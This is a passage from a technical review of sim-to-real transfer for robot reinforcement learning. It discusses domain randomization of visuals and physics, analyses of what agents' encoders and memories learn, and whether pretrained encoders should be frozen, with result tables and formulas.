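Solid colors and varied lighting provided most of the improvement, and realistic textures added another 15 to 18 points. The test scenes also had realistic textures, which favors agents trained with them. The final policy succeeded 83% of the time on real doors, but Xue and colleagues compared the randomization settings only in simulation.

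Which visual properties are useful to randomize during training depends on what will change afterward. *VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid in simulation while varying the light and the camera. The success rate was 41% without randomization in training, 48% with only the camera randomized, 87% with only the lighting randomized and 90% with both.

Another approach is to copy the real scene. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged colored blobs fitted to photographs. A computer can then quickly redraw the scene from new viewpoints. *GaussGym* (2025) reports 100,000 simulation steps per second on one graphics card, across 4,096 simulated robots in 128 scenes. According to *GASE* (2026), policies trained in such copies succeed more than 60% of the time on real robots, within 10% of the rate for policies trained on real data. *RoboRender* (2026) instead turns simulator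 output into photorealistic video, and calls the images from standard randomization "visually incoherent".

*GS-Playground* (2026) compares four agents trained by reinforcement learning to grasp a block with a robot arm. One trained in a splat copy of the real scene, and the other three each trained in a different conventional simulator (MuJoCo Playground, ManiSkill3 or Isaac Lab). The task, network, training settings and randomization were the same for all four. On the real robot, the agent trained in the splat copy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and the other three never succeeded.

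The *GS-Playground* experiment shows that a realistic copy beats a plain rendering with mild randomization. *GS-Playground* randomized only camera position, brightness, contrast and exposure, and none of the agents saw random textures. Its result therefore does not contradict Sadeghi and Levine's, in which random textures beat a realistic scan. Whether a realistic copy would beat heavy texture randomization is still open. Splat scenes keep the lighting from the original photographs, and adjusting brightness and color only partly makes up for this.

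### Two arms, with and without randomization

Success rates can't show how the encoder has changed. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained matched agents and examined their networks. Each agent controlled one of two simulated robot arms and had to reach a red ball. Agents with the Fetch arm chose how to move its gripper to reach a ball on a table. Agents with the Jaco arm had the harder task of setting the speed of six joints to reach a ball anywhere in a 40-centimeter cube.

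Every agent received a 64-by-64-pixel color image, and half of them also received joint sensing, the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent memory and an output layer. The only reward was one point for coming within 10 centimeters of the ball's center. For half the agents, the simulator changed the colors and textures of everything except the ball at every step. Two arms, two kinds of visuals and two kinds of input made eight settings, and the researchers trained five agents with different random seeds in each.

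The table gives average success rates. All tests used the simulator's plain visuals, with one change at a time. "Frozen memory" means the researchers held the memory state at its average value.

| Arm | Random visuals in training | Joint sensing | No change | Red cube added | Camera moved 20 cm | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 100.0% | 77.5% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 100.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
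| Fetch | Yes | No | 98.3% | 91.3% | 9.3% | 65.8% |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 96.3% | 15.3% | 83.8% |
| Jaco | No | No | 99.5% | 27.4% | 39.4% | 91.9% |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 99.5% | 25.8% | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 65.0% | 63.6% | 14.1% | 42.2% |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 97.0% | 35.6% | 74.6% |

The red cube had the same color and width as the ball. With the cube in view, Fetch agents with joint sensing succeeded 24% of the time if they had trained on plain visuals and 96% if they had trained on random visuals. The agents trained on plain visuals were probably looking for red, since they succeeded 99.5% of the time with a blue ball in view instead. Fetch agents without joint sensing, also trained on plain visuals, did better with the cube (78%). Dai and colleagues suggest that these agents developed better vision because they had to find their own arm in the image.

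Randomization made color useless in the toy room, but not here, because the ball was always red in training. It probably did make color unreliable, since a patch of the table or the arm could also turn red, and the agent then needed shape to pick out the ball.

The 96% needs a large caveat. In a second test, the researchers took the best agent from each setting and moved the cube to nine different positions. With joint sensing, the Fetch agent trained on random visuals succeeded 49% of the time, and the one trained on plain visuals 35%. The paper concludes that position matters little because success varied little among the nine positions, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of agent succeeded 96% of the time in one test and 49% in the other. The lower figure fits better with what Tobin and colleagues found when they, like Dai and colleagues, left other objects out of training.

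Nearly all the agents failed when the camera was moved. Randomization raised Fetch's success from almost nothing to 9% and 15%, but did not help Jaco. It also did not protect Jaco against dim light, where agents with joint sensing succeeded 59% of the time if trained on plain visuals and 44% if trained on randomized ones. Training had varied colors and textures but never the camera's position or the light on the ball, and the agents became robust mainly to the kind of change they had seen in training.

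In one setting, randomization also changed which sensor the agent used. When the researchers made the robot transparent, success fell to almost zero in seven of the eight settings, but the Jaco agents with random visuals and joint sensing still reached the ball 92% of the time. During their training, the arm's appearance had changed at every step while the joint readings stayed accurate, which made the readings a more reliable way to locate the arm. The same was true for the Fetch agents, yet they succeeded only 2% of the time. A transparent arm also produces a very strange image, which may have caused some of the failures.

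### Filters, layers and redundancy

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a layer slides across its input, responding strongly wherever the input matches the pattern in the grid. Dai and colleagues compared the filters of all 40 agents in two ways. They measured a filter's size by its norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. To measure its spatial structure, they split it into waves of different frequencies and calculated

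$$H = -\sum_{u,v} p_{u,v}\log p_{u,v}$$

where $p_{u,v}$ is the share of the filter's power at frequency $(u,v)$. An untrained filter has its power spread over all frequencies, so $H$ is high. A clear pattern such as a stripe or an edge concentrates the power in a few frequencies and lowers $H$.

Randomization made the filters larger, mostly in the second layer, and gave them more spatial structure, mostly in the first. The researchers generated the images that each filter responded to most strongly. Agents trained on plain visuals had simpler and more colorful filters, and for Fetch, many second-layer filters responded to red. Agents trained on random visuals had more edge detectors in the first layer and had second-layer filters that responded to something like a red ball on a blue-green background.

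The statistical tests behind the size and structure results give p-values as low as $10^{-27}$, but they treat every filter as an independent sample. Filters from the same network trained together, so the effective sample size is closer to 40 agents than to thousands of filters. The direction of the effect is believable, but the p-values overstate how certain it is.

Dai and colleagues expected randomization to make the encoder more redundant, so that other filters could compensate for a missing one. They tested this by switching off the filters one at a time in the best agent from each setting. The agents trained on random visuals were no less sensitive to losing a filter. They did better on noisy images only because they started from a higher success rate. The test is not very informative for Fetch, because losing a single filter hardly affected any of the Fetch agents.

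Another test measured how long each layer kept learning something useful. The researchers took a trained agent, replaced one layer's weights with those from an earlier point in training, and tested the agent again. If it still succeeded, the later changes to that layer had made no difference to the task. Agents trained with random visuals needed weights from later in training, so their layers had kept learning something useful for longer. This lasted longest in the Jaco agent with random visuals and no joint sensing.

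### The effect on memory

Training on random visuals also made the agents depend more on memory. Without joint sensing, freezing the memory lowered Fetch's success from 98% to 66% for agents trained on random visuals, but only from 100% to 99% for those trained on plain ones. The same pattern appears in all four pairs of settings. The researchers froze the memory at its average state, rather than setting it to zeros, to keep the policy's input familiar.

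Dai and colleagues conclude that neither arm needs memory for this task unless the visuals are random. They don't test what the memory does. It may combine several glimpses of the scene. If the background changes at every step, averaging over several images may give a better estimate of the ball's position than a single image. The agents apparently still combined images in the test, which used plain visuals. Freezing the memory of agents whose visuals changed only between episodes would be a good check. The researchers trained some agents that way but report no memory test on them.

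The agents seem to have needed a memory but little training of its recurrent weights. In the layer test, most agents still worked after the researchers reset the recurrent layer to its original random weights. This is compatible with the agents needing memory, because a recurrent layer with random weights still mixes past inputs into its state, and the next layer can use that mixture.

### The entanglement score

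To find out whether the networks ignored changes in appearance, the researchers recorded the activations in each layer during the different tests (plain visuals, added noise, a reflective surface and so on). They compressed each set of activations to a point in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar activations close together. They then measured how thoroughly the points from different tests mixed. For $B$ points, with $x_n$ the position of a point and $y_n$ the test it came from, the entanglement score is

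$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\log\frac{\sum_{a\neq n,\;y_a=y_n} e^{-\|x_n-x_a\|^2/T}}{\sum_{b\neq n} e^{-\|x_n-x_b\|^2/T}}$$

The denominator sums a point's closeness to all the other points, and the numerator sums its closeness only to those from the same test. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. If all of a point's neighbors come from its own test, the fraction is 1 and the point contributes zero. If $k$ equally common tests are completely mixed, the fraction is about $1/k$ and the score is about $\log k$, or 1.9 for seven tests. A high score means the layer produces similar activations however the scene looks.

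The agents trained on random visuals scored higher in every layer, in all four pairs of settings. For Jaco with joint sensing, the first convolutional layer scored 0.65 with random visuals and 0.11 with plain training, and the memory layer scored 1.37 and 0.66. For Fetch with joint sensing, the memory layer scored 1.15 with random visuals and 0.45 with plain training. Scores were also generally higher in deeper layers, even without randomization, so these layers discard some differences in appearance under either kind of training.

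The scores are useful mainly for comparison with one another, because they depend on a two-dimensional picture that distorts distances and the paper gives $T = 0$, which would mean dividing by zero. An encoder that ignored its input would also score high, but these agents find the ball, so their encoders do use the input. Even the highest scores are well short of complete mixing. In the paper's pictures, the points from tests that change the whole image, such as added noise or different lighting, remain the most separate from the normal ones.

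### An arm that failed on plain visuals

Oddly, the Jaco agents trained on random visuals without joint sensing did well on random visuals but succeeded only 65% of the time on the simulator's plain ones, which should be easier. Agents trained on the plain visuals reached 99.5%, so the task was not too hard.

Dai and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the randomization. A network that overfits has usually learned the peculiarities of its training examples, but these examples were extremely varied, and the agents seem to have adapted to the variety itself. Agents whose visuals changed only between episodes showed the same gap, so constant flicker was not the cause.

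This can happen because training optimizes the agent's average performance over the scenes that the simulator draws. If every surface gets its own random color and texture, a scene in which they all look plain is possible but very rare, so failing in it barely affects the average. The simulator therefore has to draw realistic scenes often enough for the agent to learn from them, not just include them in its range.

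Joint sensing raised success on plain visuals to 99% and closed the gap, which suggests that agents without it had trouble finding the arm. The Jaco arm is nearly uniform in color, so random textures may have made its parts easier to tell apart. An encoder that relied on those contrasts would lose them on a plain arm. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the entanglement scores are consistent with a weaker encoder. Without joint sensing, randomization raised the score in Jaco's memory layer only from 0.68 to 0.73.

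### Separate representations for dark and light

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, seem to report the opposite of the entanglement result. One of their tasks was CartPole, a simple simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They randomized the background color once per episode. In one experiment, they used only very dark and very light backgrounds. They then showed the trained agent the same situations against different colors and plotted the activations of its last hidden layer with t-SNE. The activations for dark and light backgrounds formed clearly separate groups, which means the agent represented the two differently even though it had learned to play with both.

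Their alternative was to train on a single background and add a penalty, or regularizer, to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\|f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the normal image, $\phi(s)$ is the same image with a random background, and $f_\theta$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The penalty grows when the two versions produce different activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this penalty, the agent's activations for dark and light backgrounds overlapped.

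The regularized agent also performed better. When the backgrounds covered half of all possible colors, it scored consistently high, while the ordinary randomized agent learned less well and its scores varied with the color. In a car-racing game that allowed every background color, the randomized agent failed to learn, while the regularized one learned and handled a wide range of backgrounds. But both kinds of agent did badly on CartPole backgrounds darker than any in training.

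Slaoui and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much a change in appearance can affect total reward. Let $K$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities per unit of change in the image, and let $d$ be the largest difference between two visual styles. At each step, the action probabilities differ by at most $Kd$. Different actions also lead to different situations, so by step $t$ the difference can reach $(t+1)Kd$. With rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$, and later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, this gives

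$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}\,K d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the expected rewards under the two styles. For a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to predict actual scores. It does show that lowering $K$ limits the possible damage, and the penalty is a way of doing that.

Separate representations don't always do harm. In a tiny grid world with two equally good routes, the randomized and regularized agents both solved the task easily. The regularized agent always took the same route under both visual settings, and the randomized agent did so 86% of the time.

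Dai and colleagues compare randomized training with plain training and find that randomization makes representations more alike. Slaoui and colleagues compare it mainly with a regularization method designed to make representations alike, and find that randomization does this less effectively. Only one of Slaoui and colleagues' measurements includes all three kinds of agent, and it agrees with both findings. When only the background color changed, the standard deviation of the agent's estimate of future reward was 10.1 for the agent trained on one background, 6.2 for the randomized agent and 3.7 for the regularized one.

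The visual changes used in CartPole also make separate groups more likely. Changing the background from dark to light alters most of the image, and changes to the whole image were also the least mixed in Dai and colleagues' agents. The dark and light training sets had no intermediate colors to connect them. Because the color stayed the same throughout an episode, the agent could learn a different way of playing for each color, which is harder when the visuals change at every step.

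Reward alone does not train the agent to merge the two representations if both lead to good actions. Randomization only requires the agent to act well in each version of the scene, so any merging is a by-product. The regularizer trains the agent to merge them directly, but it needs pairs of images that show the same situation in two styles. A simulator can easily produce these pairs. Matching simulated images to real ones is harder, and alignment methods usually have to work without exact pairs.

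## Encoders trained outside the simulator

Randomization and regularizers are meant to improve an encoder while it trains in the simulator. The alternative is to train the encoder $\phi$ elsewhere, freeze its weights, and use reward in the simulator to train only the memory $f$ and the policy $\pi$.

A simulator can shape an encoder through omission, false regularities and coverage, and freezing the encoder prevents all three. If the simulator has no ambulances, an encoder trained on street photographs can still respond to them. If the ball is always red in the simulator, the encoder keeps whatever features it had for shape. A collision rule that limits where the agent goes can't leave the encoder undertrained.

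The simulator's flaws can still affect the memory and policy in the same three ways. The policy never had a reason to pull over for an ambulance. It can still learn to walk to the red object, because a good encoder represents color as well as shape. It also trains only on the feature vectors that simulated images produce, so if real images produce different ones, it has to act on inputs it never encountered.

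Two studies from 2021 trained encoders on simulated images without the simulator's reward. Because they changed only the training signal, they help to show how much of the problem comes from reward.

### Reward and curiosity as training signals

Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, trained two networks side by side in Habitat. One was a representation model, which received two altered versions of each image (cropped, flipped or recolored) and learned to give them similar features, unlike those of other images. The other was a policy with its own encoder, which explored scanned buildings to collect the images. Before rescaling, its reward was

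$$r_t = 1 - \text{sim}(z_t^1, z_t^2)$$

where $z_t^1$ and $z_t^2$ are the model's features for two versions of the current view, and sim measures how similar they are. The policy earned most from views that the model had not yet mastered, so it kept looking for new ones.

After 10 million steps, the researchers tested each encoder by training only a linear classifier on top of it to sort real photographs into 59 kinds of indoor scene. Random guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time if every kind were equally common.

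| Encoder | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to reach given coordinates | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Curious policy | 4.7% | 18.3% |
| Untrained network | 9.2% | 27.6% |
| Representation model | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| Network trained on labeled ImageNet photographs | 54.6% | 85.2% |

The curious policy and the representation model trained on the same images, so the gap between 4.7% and 21.2% comes from the training signal, not the simulator's appearance. Training on reward made both policies' encoders less useful for this test than encoders with random weights.

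That result may overstate the damage. Ten million steps is few compared with the 500 million that Monaci and colleagues used, and reaching given coordinates hardly requires vision. When Du and colleagues froze an untrained encoder for that task, the agent did just as well. Recognizing scenes is also a different skill from navigating. In the image-goal task, path efficiency was 1.9% with the frozen ImageNet encoder, 3.2% with the curiosity-trained encoder, and 2.1% for an agent trained from scratch. All three agents succeeded less than 6% of the time, so they had barely begun to learn.

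### Choosing an encoder for a robot finger

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, asked which properties of an encoder predict whether the agent will work out of distribution ("OOD"), meaning in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Their robot was a single finger with three joints that had to touch a cube or push it to a goal. They trained 240 encoders as variational autoencoders, in which the encoder compresses an image to ten numbers and a second network redraws the image from them. Then they froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs by reinforcement learning in simulation.

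The researchers tried 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot with no further training, and many got close to a red cube. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders scored well on a test described below and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within five centimeters of the cube. For pushing, the paper shows successful episodes but gives no success rate on the robot.

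The encoders had trained on cubes of eight colors, and adding noise to their training images improved transfer, though the work did not use domain randomization in the usual sense. The scene, one finger and one object in a bowl, was also much simpler than a house.

An encoder's accuracy in reconstructing its training images predicted the agent's reward, both in training and on cube colors that the encoder had seen but the policy had not. It did not predict reward in simulation when the images were new to the encoder too, and it only weakly predicted results on the robot. Disentanglement, in which each feature tracks a single property such as the cube's position, correlated weakly with success, but the correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared equally informative encoders.

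The best predictor was a probe's error on images unlike those it had trained on. The probe estimated the joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and color from the encoder's features. Encoders whose probes had low error on real images tended to produce policies that worked on the real robot. Training such a probe takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to learn to reach the cube, so it is an efficient way to reject bad encoders, though it requires some labeled real images. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) also proposes an efficient proxy for ranking encoders, and reports that it still correlates with performance after fine-tuning.

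### Encoders trained on real images

Most recent projects use an encoder that someone else trained on real photographs or video. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations*, Silwal and colleagues tested five such encoders, all frozen, on five tasks with three robots: a three-fingered hand, an arm and a wheeled robot. When the policies for the hand and arm learned from real demonstrations, simulated results predicted real ones well, with the correlation of 0.895 mentioned earlier. Averaged over all five tasks, the encoders ranked the same in simulation and reality, except that third and fourth place swapped.

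Using a frozen encoder was not enough to make policies that learned from simulated demonstrations work on real robots. With every encoder, the arm picked up a bottle in 70% to 87% of simulated episodes but never on the real robot. Success at reaching a target fell from at least 80% to zero. The researchers had not matched the simulator's physics to the robots, so vision may not be the main cause of these failures.

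The exception was image-goal navigation, the only task that used reinforcement learning. The agents trained for 600 million steps in 800 scanned buildings, then ran ten episodes in a real apartment.

| Encoder | Simulation | Real apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch in the simulator | 35% | 10% |
| R3M | 25% | 20% |
| CLIP | 39% | 20% |
| MVP | 60% | 50% |
| VC-1 Base | 61% | 60% |
| VC-1 Large | 60% | 90% |

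The last three performed almost equally well in simulation but very differently in reality, although ten episodes is too few to be sure of their order. Even with the frozen encoders, transfer was close to zero until the researchers matched the simulated camera's field of view to that of the real one.

In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split. They used reinforcement learning on top of frozen encoders to train a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole with two millimeters of clearance, then tested the three best encoders on a real robot, with 30 attempts each. A small transformer from DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabeled images, succeeded 82% of the time in simulation and 67% on the robot. A convolutional DINOv3 network fell from 73% to 3%, and SigLIP2, which learned from images with captions, fell from 73% to 10%.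 Pre-training on real images evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on simulated ones will work on a robot, and success rates in simulation gave little indication of which encoders would fail.

Marangola and colleagues combined a frozen encoder with randomization. They varied textures, lighting and camera position, and filled the backgrounds with about 27,000 natural images.

### Adding new skills beside the old weights

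He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, set out the case for protecting a pre-trained encoder during reinforcement learning. They argue that if the encoder trains on simulated images, its features for real images drift away from what they were. They write this drift as

$$\Delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{real}}[\phi_{\text{sim}}(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{real}}[\phi_{\text{pre}}(o)]\,\big\|$$

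where $\phi_{\text{pre}}$ is the encoder before training in the simulator and $\phi_{\text{sim}}$ is the encoder after it. The formula compares averages, so it could be zero even if the features of every single image had changed. A large value isn't always harmful either, since the policy trains along with the encoder and may adapt to the new features. The formula describes the worry better than it measures the damage.

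Their navigation model first learned from 100 hours of real video. In simulation, they froze it and trained only a copy of its cross-attention layers, which relate the robot's possible movements to what the camera shows:

$$Q' = \psi(Q;\Theta_{\text{frozen}}) + Z\big(\psi(Z(Q);\Theta_{\text{copy}})\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the attention layer, $Q$ represents the candidate movements, and each $Z$ is a linear layer whose weights start at zero. The copy therefore contributes nothing at first, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. During training, the copy gradually starts to correct the model.

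In photorealistic simulated scenes with obstacles, this model succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 39% when reinforcement learning changed the pre-trained action layers directly. The second version apparently left the visual encoder unchanged too, so preserving the encoder may not be enough if training overwrites the layers that use it.

Reinforcement learning in simulation raised the model's real-world success rate from 32% to 51% on wheeled robots and from 34% to 55% on four-legged robots. Because these tests compare the model before and after that training, they show that the new skills transferred, but not how much freezing contributed.

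*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots that assemble parts by sight and touch. The policy trains in simulation on features from a frozen encoder, and both run unchanged on the real robot.

### Frozen and trainable encoders on real robots

Two of these projects ran the direct comparison. Every policy in the table was trained in simulation and tested on a real robot. The navigation and cube-pushing results are for VC-1 Large, with and without random shifts and color changes to the training images. The other policies used DINOv3 and learned by imitating a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

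| Task | Training | Frozen | Trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-goal navigation, plain images | Reinforcement learning | 90% | 60% |
| Image-goal navigation, altered images | Reinforcement learning | 80% | 90% |
| Peg insertion | Imitating a teacher | 23% | 7% |
| Aligning a T-shaped block | Imitating a teacher | 30% | 17% |
| Pushing a cube, plain images | Imitating demonstrations | 2% | 23% |
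| Pushing a cube, altered images | Imitating demonstrations | 3% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with a frozen encoder and 15 of 20 with a trainable one, which is no evidence of a difference. The trainable encoder did better with altered images, as expected if variation protects an encoder that is still learning, but only by three episodes.

Freezing the encoder looks better in the two tasks with a teacher. The frozen version succeeded 7 times out of 30 against 2 for the trainable version in one task, and 9 against 5 in the other, so either gap alone could be chance. Marangola and colleagues also gave both versions the same computing time, and training the encoder uses up much of it, so the trainable version probably had less practice.

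The cube-pushing results suggest the opposite. The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that the cube covered, and all four scores are poor.

*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, without numbers. It used a pre-trained vision-language model as the encoder of a network that plans a humanoid robot's movements. The planner learned by imitating simulated episodes, and all the episodes about following a person used the same human model. With the encoder frozen, the robot followed many different people in the real world, but after the encoder was fine-tuned, it recognized only people who looked like the one in the simulator.

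Fine-tuning also led the planner to start ignoring the command, because when a chair was in view, the command was usually to sit on it. Hu and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the data. They re-rendered the episodes with many different people, and they blacked out the image in 30% of training samples so that the planner had to rely on the command. They say they did not study any of this systematically.

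### Features that a frozen encoder lacks

The main objection to freezing the encoder is that the policy can't recover information the encoder discards. If $\phi(o_1, g) = \phi(o_2, g)$ for two views $o_1$ and $o_2$ that require different actions, the agent has a blind spot like those Ramakrishnan and colleagues described, but caused by the encoder instead of the simulator.

Hu and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. Their robot reacted faster and moved more smoothly with the fine-tuned encoder than with the frozen one, especially when following someone. They suspect that the frozen encoder's features indicate that a person is present but are almost the same for a person at 39 degrees and one at 40.

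*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured drop in success from freezing an encoder. Its small policy learned from demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policy succeeded 97.0% of the time when its encoder, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), was fine-tuned, and 77.2% when the encoder was frozen. The same network trained from random weights succeeded 78.1% of the time, so freezing the encoder eliminated the benefit of pre-training.

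This test favors adaptation because the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, where specializing the encoder has no downside. Imitation also supplies a correct action at every step, which is a much clearer signal than reward. But Du and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning, an agent searching for objects learned much more slowly when reward updated its curiosity-trained encoder. They attribute this to noise in the signal.

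With enough training, fine-tuning with reward can improve a good encoder, at least in the simulator. Fine-tuning VC-1 Large raised its simulated navigation success from 60% to 71% with plain images and from 69% to 76% with altered ones, although one table in the paper swaps these two pairs of figures. The gain did not appear in the real apartment.

Designers can also keep the encoder frozen and give the policy more of its output. Marangola and colleagues found that DINOv3's single summary vector was not enough for precise manipulation, so they used its features for 196 patches of the image and trained a small layer with reward to select from them. In Bono and colleagues' DEBiT agent, the second, trainable encoder can supply features that the frozen one lacks, but it is again exposed to the simulator's simplifications.

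## How randomized physics teaches an agent to identify its own dynamics

Freezing a pre-trained encoder keeps an agent from learning some of the simulator's visual flaws, but its memory and policy still learn from the simulator's physics. Mass, friction and motor delay don't show up in a single observation. Two tables can look the same but differ in friction, and the agent can only tell them apart by pushing something across each one and observing how far it slides.

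Dynamics randomization varies these hidden quantities during training, usually between episodes. The evidence that it works comes from tests of reinforcement learning agents on real arms, hands and legged robots, but their memory has been studied directly in simulation. Most of these agents receive measured positions and speeds instead of images, so the encoder matters little here.

### Two tables and three pushes

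Suppose a robot has to push a puck onto a target ten times, and the puck returns to the same starting spot after each push. The table is either slippery or rough, and the two look identical. The robot can choose among three pushes, which earn the following points.

| Push | Slippery table | Rough table |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0 | 1 |

If the simulated table is always rough, the best policy is to push hard every time, which earns 10 points. The agent learns that force as a constant in its weights, and training never rewards it for remembering how earlier pushes went. It therefore pushes just as hard on a slippery table and scores zero.

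Now suppose the simulator picks one of the two tables at random for each episode. An agent without memory observes the same thing before every push, so it has to follow the same rule every time. Always pushing gently earns 10 points on one table and none on the other, an average of 5. Always pushing hard also averages 5, as does any mixture of the two. The best it can do is push moderately, which earns 6 points.

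An agent with memory can start with a moderate push, observe how far the puck slides, and choose the right force for the other nine pushes. It earns 9.6 points on either table. The extra 3.6 points reward the agent for remembering information about friction, although the training signal has no explicit friction term.

Training maximizes domain randomization's usual average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}[J(\theta, \mu)]$, but the simulator now draws physical parameters $\mu$ from the range $\rho$. These parameters affect what happens, but the policy doesn't receive them as input, so it can adapt to them only through its history. Engineers use the term system identification for working out a machine's physical properties from its behavior. The identification is implicit when a network does this without outputting an estimate.

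### A recurrent policy on a real arm

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a Fetch arm that pushed a puck to a random target on a table. The simulator randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the delay between actions. The ranges were wide; each part of the arm, for example, could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass.

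The policy network has two branches. A recurrent branch receives the current state and the previous action, which it uses to infer the physics. The other branch receives the current state and the target. During training, a second network, called the critic, estimates future reward to guide the policy's learning. Unlike the policy, the critic receives the true physics parameters, which makes its guidance more accurate. The real robot doesn't need these parameters because it runs only the policy.

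The researchers did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the two moved quite differently when given the same commands. The simulated tests below used randomized physics.

| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
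| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped, since the memoryless policy went from no successes in ten trials to eight in twelve. Memory may have helped too, but with so few trials, the difference between 89% with it and 67% without it could be chance. Memory also matters less here than in the example with three pushes, because the real policy chooses a new action about 25 times a second and receives the puck's current speed as input. Even without memory, it can keep pushing when the puck is falling short.

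Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one parameter held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The simulated noise changed at every step, so the agent could not identify it as it could a mass. Randomization therefore also trains an agent to tolerate disturbances, and success rates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from identification.

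The recurrent policy adapted to, or at least tolerated, physics that the researchers had not simulated. When they attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction, the policy succeeded 91% of the time.

### Estimating the parameters explicitly

Earlier in 2017, Yu, Liu and Turk had proposed a more direct design in *Preparing for the Unknown*, which Peng and colleagues summarize. It splits the agent in two:

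$$\hat{\mu}_t = e(s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \ldots, s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t, \hat{\mu}_t)$$

The estimator $e$ predicts the physical parameters from the last $k$ steps, and the policy $\pi$ receives the prediction as an input. The true parameters are available in simulation, so the estimator can learn from exact labels. But the designer has to decide in advance which parameters to estimate, and the real world may differ from the simulator in other ways.

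Another difficulty is that several sets of parameters can explain the same motion. Ding (2021), in *Not Only Domain Randomization*, gives the example of more friction in a joint offsetting less mass in the robot's limbs. The puck shows how this works. If a force $F$ pushes a puck of mass $m$ across a table with friction coefficient $\kappa$, its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{F}{m} - \kappa g$$

If gravity is rounded to 10 meters per second squared, a 2-newton push accelerates a 0.2-kilogram puck with a friction coefficient of 0.4 at 6 meters per second squared. The same push gives a 0.25-kilogram puck with a friction coefficient of 0.2 the same acceleration, so the two pucks can't be distinguished from that push alone. A 4-newton push would distinguish them, because it would accelerate the first at 16 meters per second squared and the second at 14. If the task only requires the weaker push,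 the difference doesn't matter, but training still penalizes the estimator for a wrong answer.

Ding avoids this by compressing the parameters into a shorter code and then searching for the code that best predicts what happens in the new environment. All tests of this method were in simulation.

Explicit estimation is still in use. In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) added a recurrent estimator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practices inside it. They argue that an ordinary recurrent state captures hidden parameters poorly unless training targets them. Across five simulated tasks, the average score rose from 473 to 669. The largest gain, from 168 to 555, was in a sorting task where a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right.

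Byrd and colleagues also tried training the ordinary recurrent state to predict the hidden parameter without giving the prediction to the policy. This version scored only 88 on the sorting task and 442 on average, no better than the original agent. Apparently, training a memory to hold a quantity doesn't ensure that the policy will use it. But each agent trained for only two million steps, compared with about 100 million for the puck-pushing policy, so an agent with an ordinary memory might have caught up if it had trained longer.

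### A teacher that knows the physics

A third design uses the simulator's labels, but training determines what the code contains. Kumar and colleagues used it for a walking robot in 2021 and called it Rapid Motor Adaptation. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar version to make the MIT Mini Cheetah, a nine-kilogram four-legged robot, run as fast as possible.

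A teacher policy first gets direct access to the physical parameters $d_t$, such as ground friction, extra load and motor strength. An encoder $g$ compresses twelve such numbers to a code of eight, and the main part of the policy acts on the code and the current observation $x_t$:

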